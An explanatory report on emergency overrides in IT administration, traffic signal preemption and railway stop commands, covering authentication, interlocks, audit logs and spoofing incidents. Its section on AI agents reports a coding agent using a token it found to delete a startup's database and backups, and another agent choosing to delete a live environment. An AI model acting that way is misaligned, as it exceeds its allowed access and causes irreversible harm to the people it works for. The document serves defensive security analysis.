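On 11 March 2026, attackers struck Stryker, an American medical technology company, using software that companies install to manage their staff's laptops and phones. Such software includes a command to wipe lost devices remotely. According to a BleepingComputer report cited by the security company SOCRadar, the attackers had taken over an administrator account and wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. Stryker has not publicly confirmed the full sequence of events.

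If the report is right, the management software worked as designed and carried out a valid command from an account authorized to give it. Nobody has described the account as an emergency one, but an emergency account would have had at least as much power.

A week later CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to give administrators only the permissions their work requires and to use phishing-resistant logins. It also recommended a two-person rule for the most damaging actions, such as wiping devices. Microsoft, whose software Stryker used, gave similar advice. According to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*, Microsoft wants customers to stop relying on "trusted administrators" and build the protection into the system.

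This two-person rule applies to the mass-wipe command instead of the login, so an emergency administrator can still log in alone and repair the identity provider, which rarely requires mass wiping. Requiring a second approval at login can lock everyone out, as in Microsoft's example of the administrators who could not approve each other.

### AI agents with administrator rights

In April 2026 Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a startup, along with its backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

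The database was on Railway, a cloud hosting company. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the agent had found a long-lived access token, a credential meant for software, on a developer's machine. The agent had been working in a test environment, but the token was valid for the whole account. The agent used it to send Railway a deletion command, which Railway's system carried out at once, as it would have for any script with the same token.

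A human who deleted the database through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but commands sent by software had no such delay. The backups were stored on the same volume as the live data, so a single command removed both. Railway later recovered the data.

Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by software. Because the delay is an interlock, Railway did not have to determine whether the agent had misunderstood its task, or build a way to tell an agent from a script. The delay would also protect a customer against deletions by a thief or a tired engineer, if somebody notices within two days.

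In December 2025, an Amazon service went down in parts of mainland China for 13 hours. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused the outage when it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needed two people to approve its changes, but it had the permissions of the employee using it, which were broader than expected.

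Amazon disputes this account. It says that a misconfigured role caused the outage, that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and that the outage affected one cost-tracking tool in one region. Both accounts can be true, because the permissions made the deletion possible and, according to the Financial Times's sources, the agent chose it. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have done the same damage, although a person would probably have hesitated before deleting a working environment to fix a problem in it. One of Amazon's remedies was to require peer review for access to live systems.

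Such incidents have continued. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (October 2026) is about an agent with access to a production server.

### Which checks an emergency account can do without

An emergency account has to skip some checks, but not all of them. A useful way to choose which to keep is to look at what each one depends on. A text message needs a phone network, approval by a colleague needs the colleague to be awake, and a rule about company laptops needs the system that tracks them. Any of these may be missing in an emergency. A hardware key in a safe needs only somebody who can get to the safe and a login service that is still running.

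AWS describes an emergency access route for use when its own login service fails, but the route still relies on the customer's identity provider. AWS points customers who don't want to depend on that provider to a different route. An organisation with only one of these routes should at least know which failure it has prepared for.

Keeping the credential in a physical place, such as a fireproof safe, also helps against AI agents because they can't open it. The PocketOS agent got its power from a token stored on a machine it could read. An agent can search a disk in seconds, so if an organisation keeps its emergency password in a file, perhaps for convenience during drills, any agent with access to that file could use the password.

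Alerts are more useful here than in hospitals because there are so few logins. Two emergency accounts tested every quarter produce eight expected logins a year. A reviewer can investigate any login beyond those eight, which was not feasible for the Norwegian hospitals. AWS's idea of comparing logins with a list of declared emergencies makes unexpected ones even easier to spot. This comparison doesn't catch misuse during a real emergency, when a login looks normal, so Microsoft's review after every use is still necessary.

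But an alert only starts a response. If the attackers at Stryker wiped devices at an even pace, a security team that stopped them within 15 minutes would still have lost more than 6,000. At PocketOS, nobody could have responded in nine seconds. The most damaging actions therefore need their own limits, which also apply to the emergency account. Delaying final deletion is easier than requiring a second person's approval, and it rarely gets in the way of a repair. A second approval is worthwhile for actions that can't be undone, such as wiping a laptop that has no backup. If an organisation has two emergency accounts with different holders, the second holder could give that approval even when no ordinary account is accessible.

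## Emergency vehicles and traffic signals

Signal preemption has to work too quickly for the delays and second approvals that can protect a database. So traffic departments have to protect it mainly by limiting what it can do and, more recently, by checking more carefully who is requesting it.

### One preemption, from request to recovery

When a fire engine approaches a junction where the cross street has the green, a transmitter on the engine can contact the junction directly, or the dispatch centre can ask the traffic department to clear the way for that engine. ADOT's *PS03*, a statement of needs from Arizona's transport department, calls for both. The direct request uses a separate channel, so it still works when the central network is down. It can also come over a wire rather than from the vehicle, and a wire is hard to imitate from the street. TxDOT's *Preemption by Emergency Vehicles*,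 guidance from the Texas transport department, lists a direct wire alongside light and radio as ways to make the request, and says preemption is typical at junctions next to fire stations.

A traffic signal can't give a fire engine a green at once, however urgent the call, because pedestrians who have started to cross need time to finish, and drivers on the cross street need a yellow and then a red. For the special signals that let fire engines out onto a main road, *Traffic Control Signals and Hybrid Beacons for Emergency-Vehicle Access* (2009), part of the US Federal Highway Administration's national manual, requires a steady yellow followed by a steady red for the traffic on that road.

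The clearing time determines how early the request has to arrive. Suppose the pedestrians need another 12 seconds, the yellow lasts 4, and every direction then stays red for 2 more. An engine travelling at 50 km/h covers 250 metres in those 18 seconds, so it has to brake if it is any closer when the request arrives. If cars are queueing in front of the engine, the request should come earlier still, because they need time to move.

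According to Firehouse's *Emergency Vehicle Driving and Traffic Preemption*, a traffic signal that has turned green for an ambulance stays green until the ambulance has passed through the junction, however long that takes, and then returns to normal operation.

The US Department of Transportation's *Conduct rigorous testing prior to deployment of an emergency preemption system*, a set of lessons from Virginia, Texas and Minnesota, warns that an emergency vehicle parked within sight of a signal will hold the green indefinitely if its transmitter is left running. An authorised crew on a real call can cause this by forgetting to switch the transmitter off while attending to a patient. Connecting the transmitter to the parking brake or gear lever prevents the problem by switching it off when the vehicle stops. In two of the three places, technicians had to build this connection themselves for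 some vehicles.

Recovering from a preemption takes longer than the preemption itself. Signals along a main road are usually timed so that cars released by one green light reach the next junction on green too. Preemption for a fire engine puts a junction out of step with its neighbours, and it may take several signal cycles to get back in step.

### What preemption saves and what it costs

American cities that have installed preemption report faster responses, but the best-known measurements are almost 50 years old. USDOT's *In Denver, Colorado emergency vehicle signal preemption reduced response time* (2001) summarises a 90-day study from 1977–78 that covered three fire stations and 75 signals. Firefighters timed themselves on typical routes before and after the city installed the equipment, and their times fell by 14 to 23%. They may have driven a little differently because they knew they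 were testing new equipment, but the green lights probably saved some time.

The evidence on crashes is weaker. CMF Clearinghouse's *CMF / CRF Details*, an entry in a US database of road safety measures, gives a 70% reduction in crashes. The database rates the quality of the studies behind its figures but marks this one "cannot be rated". The figure comes from St. Paul, Minnesota, and it isn't clear how much of the city had preemption at the time. A drop is plausible, since a fire engine that crosses on green doesn't have to push through traffic that has the right of way, but its exact size deserves little trust. An FHWA brief that recommends giving preemption a "new look", because it has become cheaper and easier to maintain, still lists the Denver and St. Paul studies among its sources.

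FHWA's 2006 study *Traffic Signal Preemption for Emergency Vehicles* reports that, with preemption, Plano, Texas, could achieve the same response times with fewer fire and ambulance stations than it would otherwise have needed, and that it met its response-time goal more than 90% of the time. This saves a great deal of money but makes the city dependent on the override. If preemption fails, crews lose some seconds in a city with plenty of stations, but some addresses are left too far from help in a city that built fewer stations because of preemption.

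Preemption delays other drivers. Suppose it keeps a cross street at red for an extra 30 seconds while eight cars are waiting and four more arrive. Ignoring the time the queue takes to clear, the eight lose 30 seconds each and the four about 15 on average, or five minutes in total. That is a small delay to accept for a fire engine, and no driver loses more than half a minute. The transport department concludes that the effect on traffic is not significant if a city sets the system up well, and that the benefits far outweigh it. But this depends on requests being rare, because a junction that received one every minute would hardly work.

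### Trains first, then fire engines, then buses

Several holders may want the same junction at the same time, so the signal needs an order of precedence. In Texas, railway preemption always overrides emergency vehicle preemption, because a train can't stop in time or steer around anything. Where a signal stands just beyond a level crossing, cars waiting at the red may be standing on the track. Railway preemption gives them a green so that they can drive off it. If a fire engine could cancel that green, it might save half a minute but leave people in the path of a train.

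Many cities let late buses request a slightly longer green light, which traffic engineers call transit signal priority. These requests rank below those from fire engines, but the same equipment can carry both. When Virginia's state transport department tested Fairfax County's system in its workshop, the software gave buses the same precedence as emergency vehicles. USDOT thinks "a serious situation may have occurred" if nobody had tested the system before using it on the street. A software upgrade solved the problem.

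The fault was purely one of authorisation, since the bus really was a bus.

Two emergency vehicles have the same rank. According to Firehouse, the signal gives preemption only to whichever asked first. The rule ignores urgency, so a fire engine on its way to a burning bin can get the green light before an ambulance with a dying patient. But if priority depended on how urgent each crew said its call was, every crew would have a reason to exaggerate. Under the current rule, the second crew must be ready for a red light even though their equipment works and they are authorized to use it.

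### The monitor that prevents conflicting greens

Precedence determines which request wins. A separate device prevents any request from giving a green light to two streams of traffic that would collide. *Understanding the Security of Traffic Signal Infrastructure*, by Ning, Zhang and Remias, describes how this device works in American signals.

A computer called the controller sits in a roadside cabinet and decides which lights to show. A separate unit in the same cabinet, the conflict monitor, checks the lights that are actually on against its own record of the combinations that are safe at that junction. If the controller gives a green to all four directions, the monitor overrides it and makes every light flash red. Drivers then have to work out among themselves who goes first until a technician comes and resets the monitor by hand.

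Because of this interlock, a false preemption causes a nuisance rather than a collision. The interlock checks only the lights, so it works the same way whether the command comes from a fire engine, a traffic engineer who has made a typing error, an impostor or an AI.

Flashing red is a crude fallback, and a technician may take an hour to arrive. The designers evidently preferred a slow junction to an automatic repair, which is sensible when the device has just detected that the controller can't be trusted. Letting the controller restart itself would save the technician a trip, but the cause of the conflict might still be there.

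In 2019, Ning and colleagues showed that someone with access to the equipment could get around the monitor and turn the signals green in all directions. They tested this on a standard signal system in their laboratory and another in a city's test laboratory, and believed they were the first to demonstrate it. The city patched its vulnerable cabinets and told the neighbouring counties.

The monitor is there to stop bad commands. The study found that a person who can reach it may be able to change it, but did not find that a false request from the street could defeat it. This risk of tampering is also a warning for anyone who plans to move such checks into software on a shared network. Most of the monitor's value comes from being a separate device with a single job, and making it easier to update remotely also makes it easier to tamper with.

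### From flashing lights to signed requests

The monitor keeps false requests from causing collisions at the lights, but it can't stop someone from using one to get a green light out of turn. To prevent that, the signal has to verify who sent each request.

The oldest systems that work at a distance don't check whether a request comes from a real emergency vehicle. A lamp on the vehicle flashes in a particular way, and a receiver at the junction responds to it. These systems were safe only as long as few people outside the emergency services had a suitable lamp. Some railways' emergency stop commands also lack authentication.

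Since August 2005, Section 39 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code has made it a crime to knowingly sell a "traffic signal preemption transmitter" to a "nonqualifying user". The seller faces up to a year in prison, and a nonqualifying user who operates a transmitter without authorisation faces up to six months. Either can also be fined. Owning a transmitter is not an offence under this section.

The definitions are broad. A transmitter is any mechanism that can change the timing or sequence of a traffic signal. A nonqualifying user is anyone not acting on behalf of a public agency, or a private company authorised by law, that provides fire protection, policing, medical, transit, maintenance or other services for government. Teachers who use a transmitter in class are exempt. Even a firefighter could be breaking the law by using a fire engine's own transmitter to get home sooner, because he or she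 is arguably not acting on behalf of the fire service at that moment.

The law doesn't settle who may use preemption in a given city. Road maintenance crews count as qualifying users, but few cities would want them to turn lights green on the way to a routine repair. The law is also a weak deterrent where signals accept an uncoded flash, because the flash doesn't identify the sender.

The next generation of light systems added a vehicle identity to the flash. The traffic signal can check the identity against a list, ignore vehicles that aren't on it, and log which vehicle made each request. But the identity is only a number, and the vehicle sends the same one every time, so anyone who intercepts it could reuse it to impersonate the vehicle.

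In March 2026 Hackaday reported that a researcher known as xssfox had examined one such system. Using second-hand equipment, the researcher showed that a home-made transmitter could trigger the receiver and send it a vehicle identity. The receiver was fairly strict about which signals it accepted, and at least some installations would also require a valid identity before changing the light. The codes therefore keep out people who have only a flashing lamp, but they protect much less against someone with patience and technical skill. Cities can do little about this without replacing the equipment.

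Digital certificates deal with the weakness of a fixed number. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues describe the American scheme for vehicles that communicate by radio. An authority issues certificates to vehicles in advance, each vehicle signs every message with its certificate, and the receiver checks the signature before acting on the message.

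Unlike a password, a signature can be sent without the secret ever leaving the vehicle. The fire engine uses a secret key to compute the signature from the contents of the message. The signal can check the signature with a matching public key, but neither the signal nor an eavesdropper can use that key to create a new signature. If the message includes the time, an old request can't be reused later. The certificate can also state the sender's role, such as fire engine or bus, so that one message serves for both authentication and authorisation.

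When a fire engine is stolen, somebody has to withdraw its certificate and notify every junction. If certificates expire quickly, a thief can't use one for long, but an engine that has missed a renewal won't get green lights on its next call.

For traffic signals, the second danger, refusing a genuine request, is tolerable. A fire engine that is refused a green still has its siren and blue lights, and it can cross on red with care, as crews did before preemption existed. Because a refusal delays the engine by only some seconds at each junction, traffic departments can use much stricter checks than hospitals can. However, cities that followed Plano's example counted on saving those seconds when they decided how many fire stations to build.

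### A Dutch weakness that will take until 2030 to remove

Using radio does not by itself keep impostors out. Since 2005, emergency vehicles and buses in the Netherlands have used a short-range radio system called KAR to change the lights on their route. In October 2024 a security researcher, Alwin Peppels, presented a weakness in it at a conference in The Hague. DutchNews.nl's *Ready, steady, hack* (2024) reports that Peppels had built a device that imitated the emergency services' transmitters and used it to change a light from red to green. Tens of thousands of traffic lights were vulnerable, though not the newer ones, which work differently.

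According to heise online's *Netherlands likely to replace tens of thousands of traffic lights by 2030*, the weakness could be exploited over long distances and at several junctions at once. This makes it more serious than the weaknesses of the older light-based systems. An impostor imitating a flashing lamp has to be within sight of the junction, where a camera or a police officer may see them, while one using radio may be far away.

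heise online presents the replacement as a response to Peppels's discovery, and describes it as an unexpected major project. That is probably not quite right. Security Management's *IT en OT living apart together*, from a Dutch trade magazine, cites an inquiry by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, which learned that the phase-out had begun in 2016 and would finish in 2030. The authorities had thus been replacing the system for eight years when Peppels showed why it was urgent, and the end date was still six years away. They do not seem to have published any figures on their progress since.

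Fourteen years is a long time to replace radio receivers, especially as heise online notes that many are in separate boxes, so nobody has to dismantle the traffic lights. The work is probably slow because both the junctions and the vehicles need new equipment. If a junction gives up its old receiver before every ambulance, fire engine and bus that passes through it has been converted, some of them will no longer be able to request a green light. While both systems are running, the junction is only as secure as the old one. An operator who buys an override without authentication may therefore have to keep it for a generation, and including authentication in 2005 would have been much cheaper.

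The Dutch replacement, Talking Traffic, connects signals to the internet. DOVA's *Stappenplan iVRI*, a guide for Dutch road authorities, states that the new signals can exchange data with vehicles and cyclists, use those data to manage junctions more efficiently, and give priority to a specific vehicle. This removes the old weakness, but the signals now accept data from far more people.

According to the Dutch IT magazine Computable, two other researchers, Wesley Neelen and Rik van Duijn, manipulated connected traffic signals in several Dutch cities. The signals used data from an app on cyclists' phones so that they could turn green as a bicycle approached. Neelen and van Duijn simulated an endless stream of cyclists, which kept the lights green as much as possible for an almost empty cycle path.

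The signal in this case gives priority to ordinary cyclists, so anyone with a phone is entitled to request it. No one impersonated a fire engine. A certificate could show that a phone belongs to a real person, but not that the person is riding a bicycle.

### Misleading the software without an override

The false cyclists are a simple example of how someone can change the lights without an override, by changing what the system detects. This matters more as software takes over the timing, because an optimiser chooses the timings it calculates will be best for the traffic it detects.

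In 2018, Chen and colleagues worked out how much damage this could do to I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US government that collects the position and speed of approaching vehicles by radio and sets the lights to minimise total delay. I-SIG had cut total delay by 26.6% at real junctions in Arizona and California. The researchers assumed that the attacker had only one vehicle at one junction, with a valid certificate, and that the vehicle could lie about its position and speed but not about its identity.

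In simulation, false data from that single vehicle raised total delay by as much as 68.1%. If drivers at a junction without I-SIG lose 100 hours, the system reduces this to 73.4, but the false data can raise it to about 123.4, up to 23.4% more than if the city had never installed the system. In another simulation, based on an hour of filmed traffic at a real junction, queues grew until they blocked whole approaches. While the jam lasted, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that should have taken half a minute.

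The size of the effect surprised the researchers, because the algorithm was planning for more than 100 vehicles at a time and a single one should have had little influence. They traced the effect to a shortened version of the calculation, which the developers had used because the roadside computers were too slow to run the full one in time. The shortened version was easier to manipulate. Faster computers would help, but only once about 95% of vehicles have the radios. Until then, the system has to estimate where the other vehicles are, and false data can distort that estimate too.

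None of the protections described so far would have stopped this. The certificate was genuine, and a log of overrides would have been empty. The conflict monitor would not have intervened, because the lights never showed a dangerous combination. I-SIG's hardware also enforces a minimum and a maximum length for each green, which keeps traffic on any street from waiting forever, but the bad plans stayed within those limits.

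These are simulated results, the worst the researchers could find for one system with particular settings. A congested junction is also much less serious than a collision. But a seven-minute queue delays an ambulance even if its preemption works perfectly, because a green light doesn't help when the cars ahead have nowhere to go.

### What changes when AI sets the timings

I-SIG followed an algorithm written by its designers, but newer controllers learn their own strategy. *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, from CCAT, a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, describes a test of a controller based on reinforcement learning. The software tries different timings and receives a reward when fewer cars are waiting. Raphael Stern's group at the University of Minnesota simulated four junctions in Hennepin County using real traffic patterns, and compared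 the learning controller with a fixed timetable.

With accurate data, the learning controller performed better than the fixed timetable, and fewer vehicles had to stop. When the researchers added false vehicle counts, the controller quickly got worse. The timetable was unaffected because it doesn't use traffic data. Stern expects such controllers to reach real streets before long. In Beijing, AI agents already choose the signal timings at dozens of junctions, though they may learn by a different method.

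Stern calls fixed-time signals "bulletproof when it comes to cybersecurity". They are immune to false traffic data, but not to much else. An impostor can preempt a fixed-time signal as easily as an adaptive one, and Ning and colleagues could have manipulated the same equipment whatever timetable it was running. Still, the result is a good argument for keeping a fixed timetable in every controller as a fallback for when traffic data can't be trusted, even though it is a poor way to run a city's signals on an ordinary day.

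Knowing when to switch is harder. A stuck light is obvious, but when an AI has been misled, the lights look normal and the traffic is merely bad. Since the software changes its timings all day, an engineer has no standard plan to compare them with. Stern suggests letting junctions share their counts. If one junction reports 40 cars leaving towards the next and the next reports 200 arriving, somebody should investigate. He hasn't tested this yet. It should work better against one false source than against a fault that affects every junction in the same way.

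Preemption depends heavily on where the request goes. In a conventional signal, a fire engine's request goes to the controller, which interrupts the current timings whether an engineer or an AI chose them. An AI may even help afterwards, because it can detect the queue the fire engine left behind and shorten it, while a fixed timetable does not adjust.

A city could instead pass the request to the AI as one more traffic input. The AI might then find a smoother solution, such as clearing the queue two junctions ahead. But the request would no longer be an override, since the software could give priority to 30 waiting cars instead. The request would also fail whenever the software failed. It is safer to let the AI prepare the route but keep a direct link between the fire engine and the controller.

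Alharthi and Abbas (2024), in *Simulating Cyberattacks and Defense Mechanisms Against Emergency Vehicle Preemption Systems*, go further and let a learning program decide which requests are genuine. They call this a zero-trust policy, meaning that the system doesn't trust a request just because it arrives through the proper channel. The program makes a decision as the vehicle approaches, then uses the road's sensors to check whether it drives down the street at a believable speed, as a real fire engine would, since a false one may vanish on the way. The program compares the sensor readings with its first decision and adjusts its rules.

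Their simulated network had three controllers and normally received 15 emergency vehicles an hour. They then added 800 false requests an hour.

| Scenario under attack | Vehicles that got through |
|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, no checking | 326 |
| Connected automated vehicles, no checking | 266 |
| With the zero-trust policy | 1,459 |

The automated vehicles did worse than ordinary traffic because they made room for emergency vehicles that did not exist. This weakness matters when officials want to give orders to driverless fleets.

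The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that the program can recognise a fire engine. With 800 false requests to 15 real ones, a program that refused every request would also have got the traffic moving. Alharthi and Abbas report how many vehicles cleared the network, but not how many of the real emergency vehicles got a green light. A flood of 800 false requests is also the easiest kind of attack to notice.

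Checking requests against the road's sensors is still a good idea, because it uses evidence that the sender doesn't control. It would be more useful alongside certificates than in place of them. Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time, whereas a learning program will sometimes reject a request from a real fire engine. The crew will find out about the rejection when they are 100 metres from a red light.

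### Who is on the list, and who reads the log

Certificates and coded identities both need a list of the vehicles entitled to a green light, and somebody has to decide which vehicles go on it. In the Netherlands, national law sets the conditions for being a priority vehicle. Transport Online's *Tienjarig meisje vraagt voorrang voor dierenambulances, minister zegt nee* (2026) reports that a ten-year-old girl wrote to parliament asking for animal ambulances to be given priority. In October the infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, replied that they did not meet the legal conditions and could not use blue lights and sirens to get priority in traffic.

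American practice is more local. The Virginia city that gave signal preemption to its fire trucks but not its ambulances made that decision itself. In Texas, the agency that wants preemption normally supplies the equipment, and TxDOT adds that "agreements are not required". A small fire department can therefore get started easily, but there may be no document stating which vehicles have a transmitter, what happens when the department sells an old engine, or who may ask to see the records.

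*PS03*, a detailed preemption reference design from the traffic technology company Iteris, provides for agreements between the owner of the roadside equipment and almost everyone else involved, including the owners of the emergency vehicles, the crews who use the system and the technicians who maintain it. A city that followed it would know whom to call about a lost transmitter. But the design doesn't include an auditor among the owners, managers, maintainers, suppliers and users it lists for running the system.

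Suppose a city has 40 emergency vehicles, each of which answers ten calls a day and passes 15 signals on each call. The logs would record 6,000 requests a day, too many for anyone to read, and most would look exactly alike.

But traffic departments have an advantage over the Norwegian hospitals, because a dispatch centre knows which vehicles it has sent out, when, and where to. Software can compare its calls with the signal requests and flag any request that doesn't match a call. If a request came from engine 12 while it was in its garage, either the record is wrong or somebody else is using its identity. If the engine was on the road without a call, the crew may have used the override to save time on a personal errand. Police patrols would produce some false alarms, because officers often respond to things they come across themselves. Even so, a supervisor would have perhaps a few dozen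 requests a day to check instead of 6,000.

The comparison works well only if requests are coded or signed, which is another reason to replace the old lamps. Someone also has to be willing to check. The city that worked with Ning and colleagues had 750 junctions with signals, and it was not monitoring the cabinet door alarms at any of them. The two lists also usually belong to different bodies. The traffic department has the requests but doesn't know about the calls, and the dispatch centre, which has the calls, may never see which lights its vehicles changed.

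## Emergency stop commands on railways

A fire crew can cross with care if a traffic signal stays red, but a train driver who gets no warning of a lorry stuck on the track may be unable to stop in time, because a fast train can need more than a kilometre. Many railways therefore accept a stop command from almost anyone who works on them, and some do not check who sent it.

Poland's version is called radio-stop. A driver or signaller who notices a danger sends a signal over the railway radio that triggers the emergency brake on the trains that receive it. The train's driver doesn't have to do anything, so the command works even if the driver is asleep and would work just as well if software were driving.

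An example with invented numbers shows why a railway might leave such a command unauthenticated. Suppose the railway has 100 genuine emergency stops a year, and one in ten prevents a crash. It then adds an authentication check that wrongly rejects one genuine stop in 500, perhaps because a credential has expired or because the person who saw the danger used an unregistered radio. The check would cause a crash about once every 50 years. If each crash killed ten people, that would average one death every five years, and the benefit would be only a few fewer late trains.

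The argument depends on two assumptions. One is that false stops are rare, and the other is that they cost only time.

### The Polish false stops of August 2023

On Friday 25 August 2023, somebody sent false radio-stop signals near Szczecin, in north-western Poland. The signals stopped more than 20 trains at about 23:30, and traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to a railway spokesperson quoted in CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. RAILTARGET's *Train Stops in Poland Raise Security Concerns; Police Officer Among Those Arrested* reports that on Sunday false signals halted five passenger trains and a freight train near Białystok, at the other end of the country.

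More false signals followed after the weekend. *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*, a news agency report, lists four more regions where PKP PLK, the company that manages Poland's tracks, had recorded them by one o'clock that afternoon. TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reports that the company counted 25 stopped trains, with an average delay of seven minutes.

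These counts add up to a little over 50 stopped trains. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) gives a total of nearly 100, but that includes trains that were only delayed.

The railway recovered much faster from the later stops than from the first ones. By then PKP PLK had a special team on standby, and staff probably expected false signals.

Police arrested two men in Białystok on Sunday, a few hours after the stops there. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) gives their ages as 24 and 29 and reports that they were accused of sending the signal three times that morning. One was a serving police officer. The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* (2023) reports that police found radio equipment and suspended an officer. A court then ordered both men held for three months,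 according to a Polish Press Agency report reposted by This Week in Amateur Radio. If the accusation is true, the officer was also an impostor, because working for the police does not entitle anyone to stop trains by radio.

Police quickly arrested the two men, but the false stop signals in the four other regions came after that, so other people must have sent them. Those people are hard to find because a radio-stop signal doesn't identify its sender.

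Officials and outside experts disagreed about the motive. Stanisław Żaryn, a senior official responsible for Poland's special services, said the disruption was in support of Russia, and some railway staff heard the Russian anthem over their radios. A cybersecurity website said a prank was more likely. The anthem doesn't settle the question, since a prankster could play it as easily as a saboteur. The motive affects how much worse the next attack might be, because a government that wanted to delay deliveries to Ukraine would have a reason to continue, whereas pranksters usually get bored.

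### Poland's replacement radio

Poland is replacing the old radio with GSM-R, a digital mobile network for railways that only registered radios can join. PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) names unauthorised stop signals as one of the old radio's main flaws and says GSM-R should reduce the risk considerably. The company doesn't promise to eliminate the risk, and somebody could still steal or misuse a registered radio.

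The first lines, around Warsaw and Gdańsk, switched to GSM-R on 14 December 2025. Eleven more sections began trial operation in February 2026, with full operation planned for 8 March. Together they cover about 1,500 km of Poland's roughly 19,000 km of railway, so more than nine-tenths of the network had not yet switched two and a half years after the false stops.

The project was already late in 2023. In a letter to a railway industry group, PKP PLK (2024) blamed the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and its contractors, a consortium that includes Nokia. It accused the contractors of poor-quality work and not trying hard enough to finish on time. The two sides were in mediation, and the contractors may well have disagreed with PKP PLK about who was at fault.

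Faster trains, rather than authentication, are the main reason for buying the new radio. In October 2026, PKP PLK finished testing GSM-R on the Central Railway Line, which runs south from near Warsaw. netTG.pl's *PLK zakończyły testy łączności GSM-R na CMK* (2026) gives the aim as running trains at 250 km/h, which could shorten some journeys by up to 25 minutes. GSM-R carries the data for an automatic system that supervises the driver at that speed. Telecompaper's *Polish railway carrier PKP PLK gets 9 bids for contract* puts the value of a further GSM-R contract at 735 million zlotys, for radio equipment, cable ducts and the completion of unfinished work. Spending that much just to prevent an average delay of seven minutes would be very hard to justify. Faster trains help to pay for the project, but they also mean that the busiest main lines get the new radio first, regardless of where the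 false stops happen.

GSM-R can also fail in a new way, because it needs a working network of masts and computers, while the old radio can carry a stop signal directly from one train to another. Sear, in *Weekly Wrap*, describes a fault in Britain's GSM-R that disrupted trains across southern England. Sear argues that if a railway can't be sure emergency calls will get through, the only responsible course is to limit or stop services. A network fault can therefore stop far more trains than the two men in Białystok are accused of stopping.

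### The brake command on American freight trains

Another kind of stop command, used on freight trains in the United States, has no authentication. The driver brakes by letting air out of a pipe that runs the length of the train, but if something blocks the pipe, the wagons behind the blockage may not brake. The driver can then apply the brakes from the rear by radio. The radio link connects a head-of-train device in the locomotive to an end-of-train device, which replaced the crewed caboose at the back of the train and also reports the state of the rear.

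In July 2025, CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* disclosed that the link did not authenticate the brake command. The weakness, catalogued as CVE-2025-1727, affects every version of the protocol. An impostor could bring a train to a sudden stop or cause its brakes to fail. CISA had no reports that anyone had exploited it.

SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* (2025) gives the history of the problem, mostly as told by Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits. The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the trade body that maintains the protocol, first received a report of it in 2005. Smith found it independently in 2012 and spent several years trying to get it fixed, together with a government team that later became part of CISA. The *Boston Review* published an article based on his findings in 2016, and the AAR rejected it as inaccurate.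 Eric Reuter, the other researcher, presented the same weakness at a security conference in 2018. Smith resubmitted his findings in 2024, which led to the advisory.

According to Smith, the AAR objected that the researchers had proved the danger only in a laboratory. It is reasonable to ask for proof from a real railway before replacing tens of thousands of devices, but an outside researcher can't safely or legally get it by braking somebody else's train. The AAR could have arranged a test itself through its subsidiary MxV Rail, which tests railway equipment and later hosted demonstrations of the replacement technology.

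CISA's Chris Butera partly supported the industry's view, telling SecurityWeek that an attacker would need access to railway lines, detailed knowledge of the protocol and special equipment, and that widespread attacks would be difficult without many people across the country. This is a good answer to Smith's claim that someone could shut down the entire national railway, but it is weaker on the risk of a single derailment, which would not require people across the country. CISA's advisory also rates the complexity of an attack as low, which is hard to reconcile with Butera's emphasis on expertise.

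The usual argument for leaving a stop command open hardly applies to this link. Poland's radio-stop needs many holders because anyone on the railway might be the first to see a danger, but only the locomotive pulling a particular train has any reason to command the device at its rear. Including authentication from the start would therefore not have shut out anyone who needed to stop the train. An occasional false rejection would also matter less, because the driver could normally still brake using the air pipe.

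### Whether a false stop is safe

PKP PLK said that the false radio-stop signals in 2023 had not affected railway safety, because radio-stop has no connection to the equipment that controls the traffic. When a train stops unexpectedly, the signals behind it stay red and keep the next train away. The signalling therefore acts as an interlock, and the safety of a false stop depends on it.

But the signals don't protect people from the braking itself. Standing passengers may fall. On a long freight train, heavy wagons can push or pull hard against each other if some brake before the rest, and in bad cases this can derail the train. CISA's warning about brake failure is more serious, because it means the command could leave a train without brakes.

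Where the train stops also matters. It may stop in a tunnel or on a bridge, or a long freight train may block every road crossing in a small town and keep an ambulance from reaching a patient. A seven-minute wait is unlikely to do much harm in most of these places. A wait of two and a half hours, which some trains near Szczecin may have had, is more likely to, especially in hot weather or if passengers lose patience and climb down onto the track.

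Delays from repeated stops add up. If each of the 25 trains in the later series had carried 200 people, a seven-minute delay to each train would have totalled about 580 passenger-hours. That is still a small loss compared with a crash. But the first calculation compared a rare crash with only a few late trains. If an attacker kept disrupting a region's railway for weeks, many passengers would drive instead, and because driving is far more dangerous per kilometre than taking the train, the false stops would then cause deaths as well as delays.

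False stop signals damage people's trust in the signal, and this harm is the hardest to see. If a region has one genuine emergency stop a week and somebody starts sending 20 false ones a day, only one signal in 141 is genuine. Staff who have checked 50 false alarms will be tempted to hurry through the next one, just as hospital staff stop noticing a warning they see every day. The automatic brake still stops the train, whatever the driver believes, but people decide when it can move again. The quick recovery in Poland could therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on how carefully staff looked for a real danger before restarting each train.

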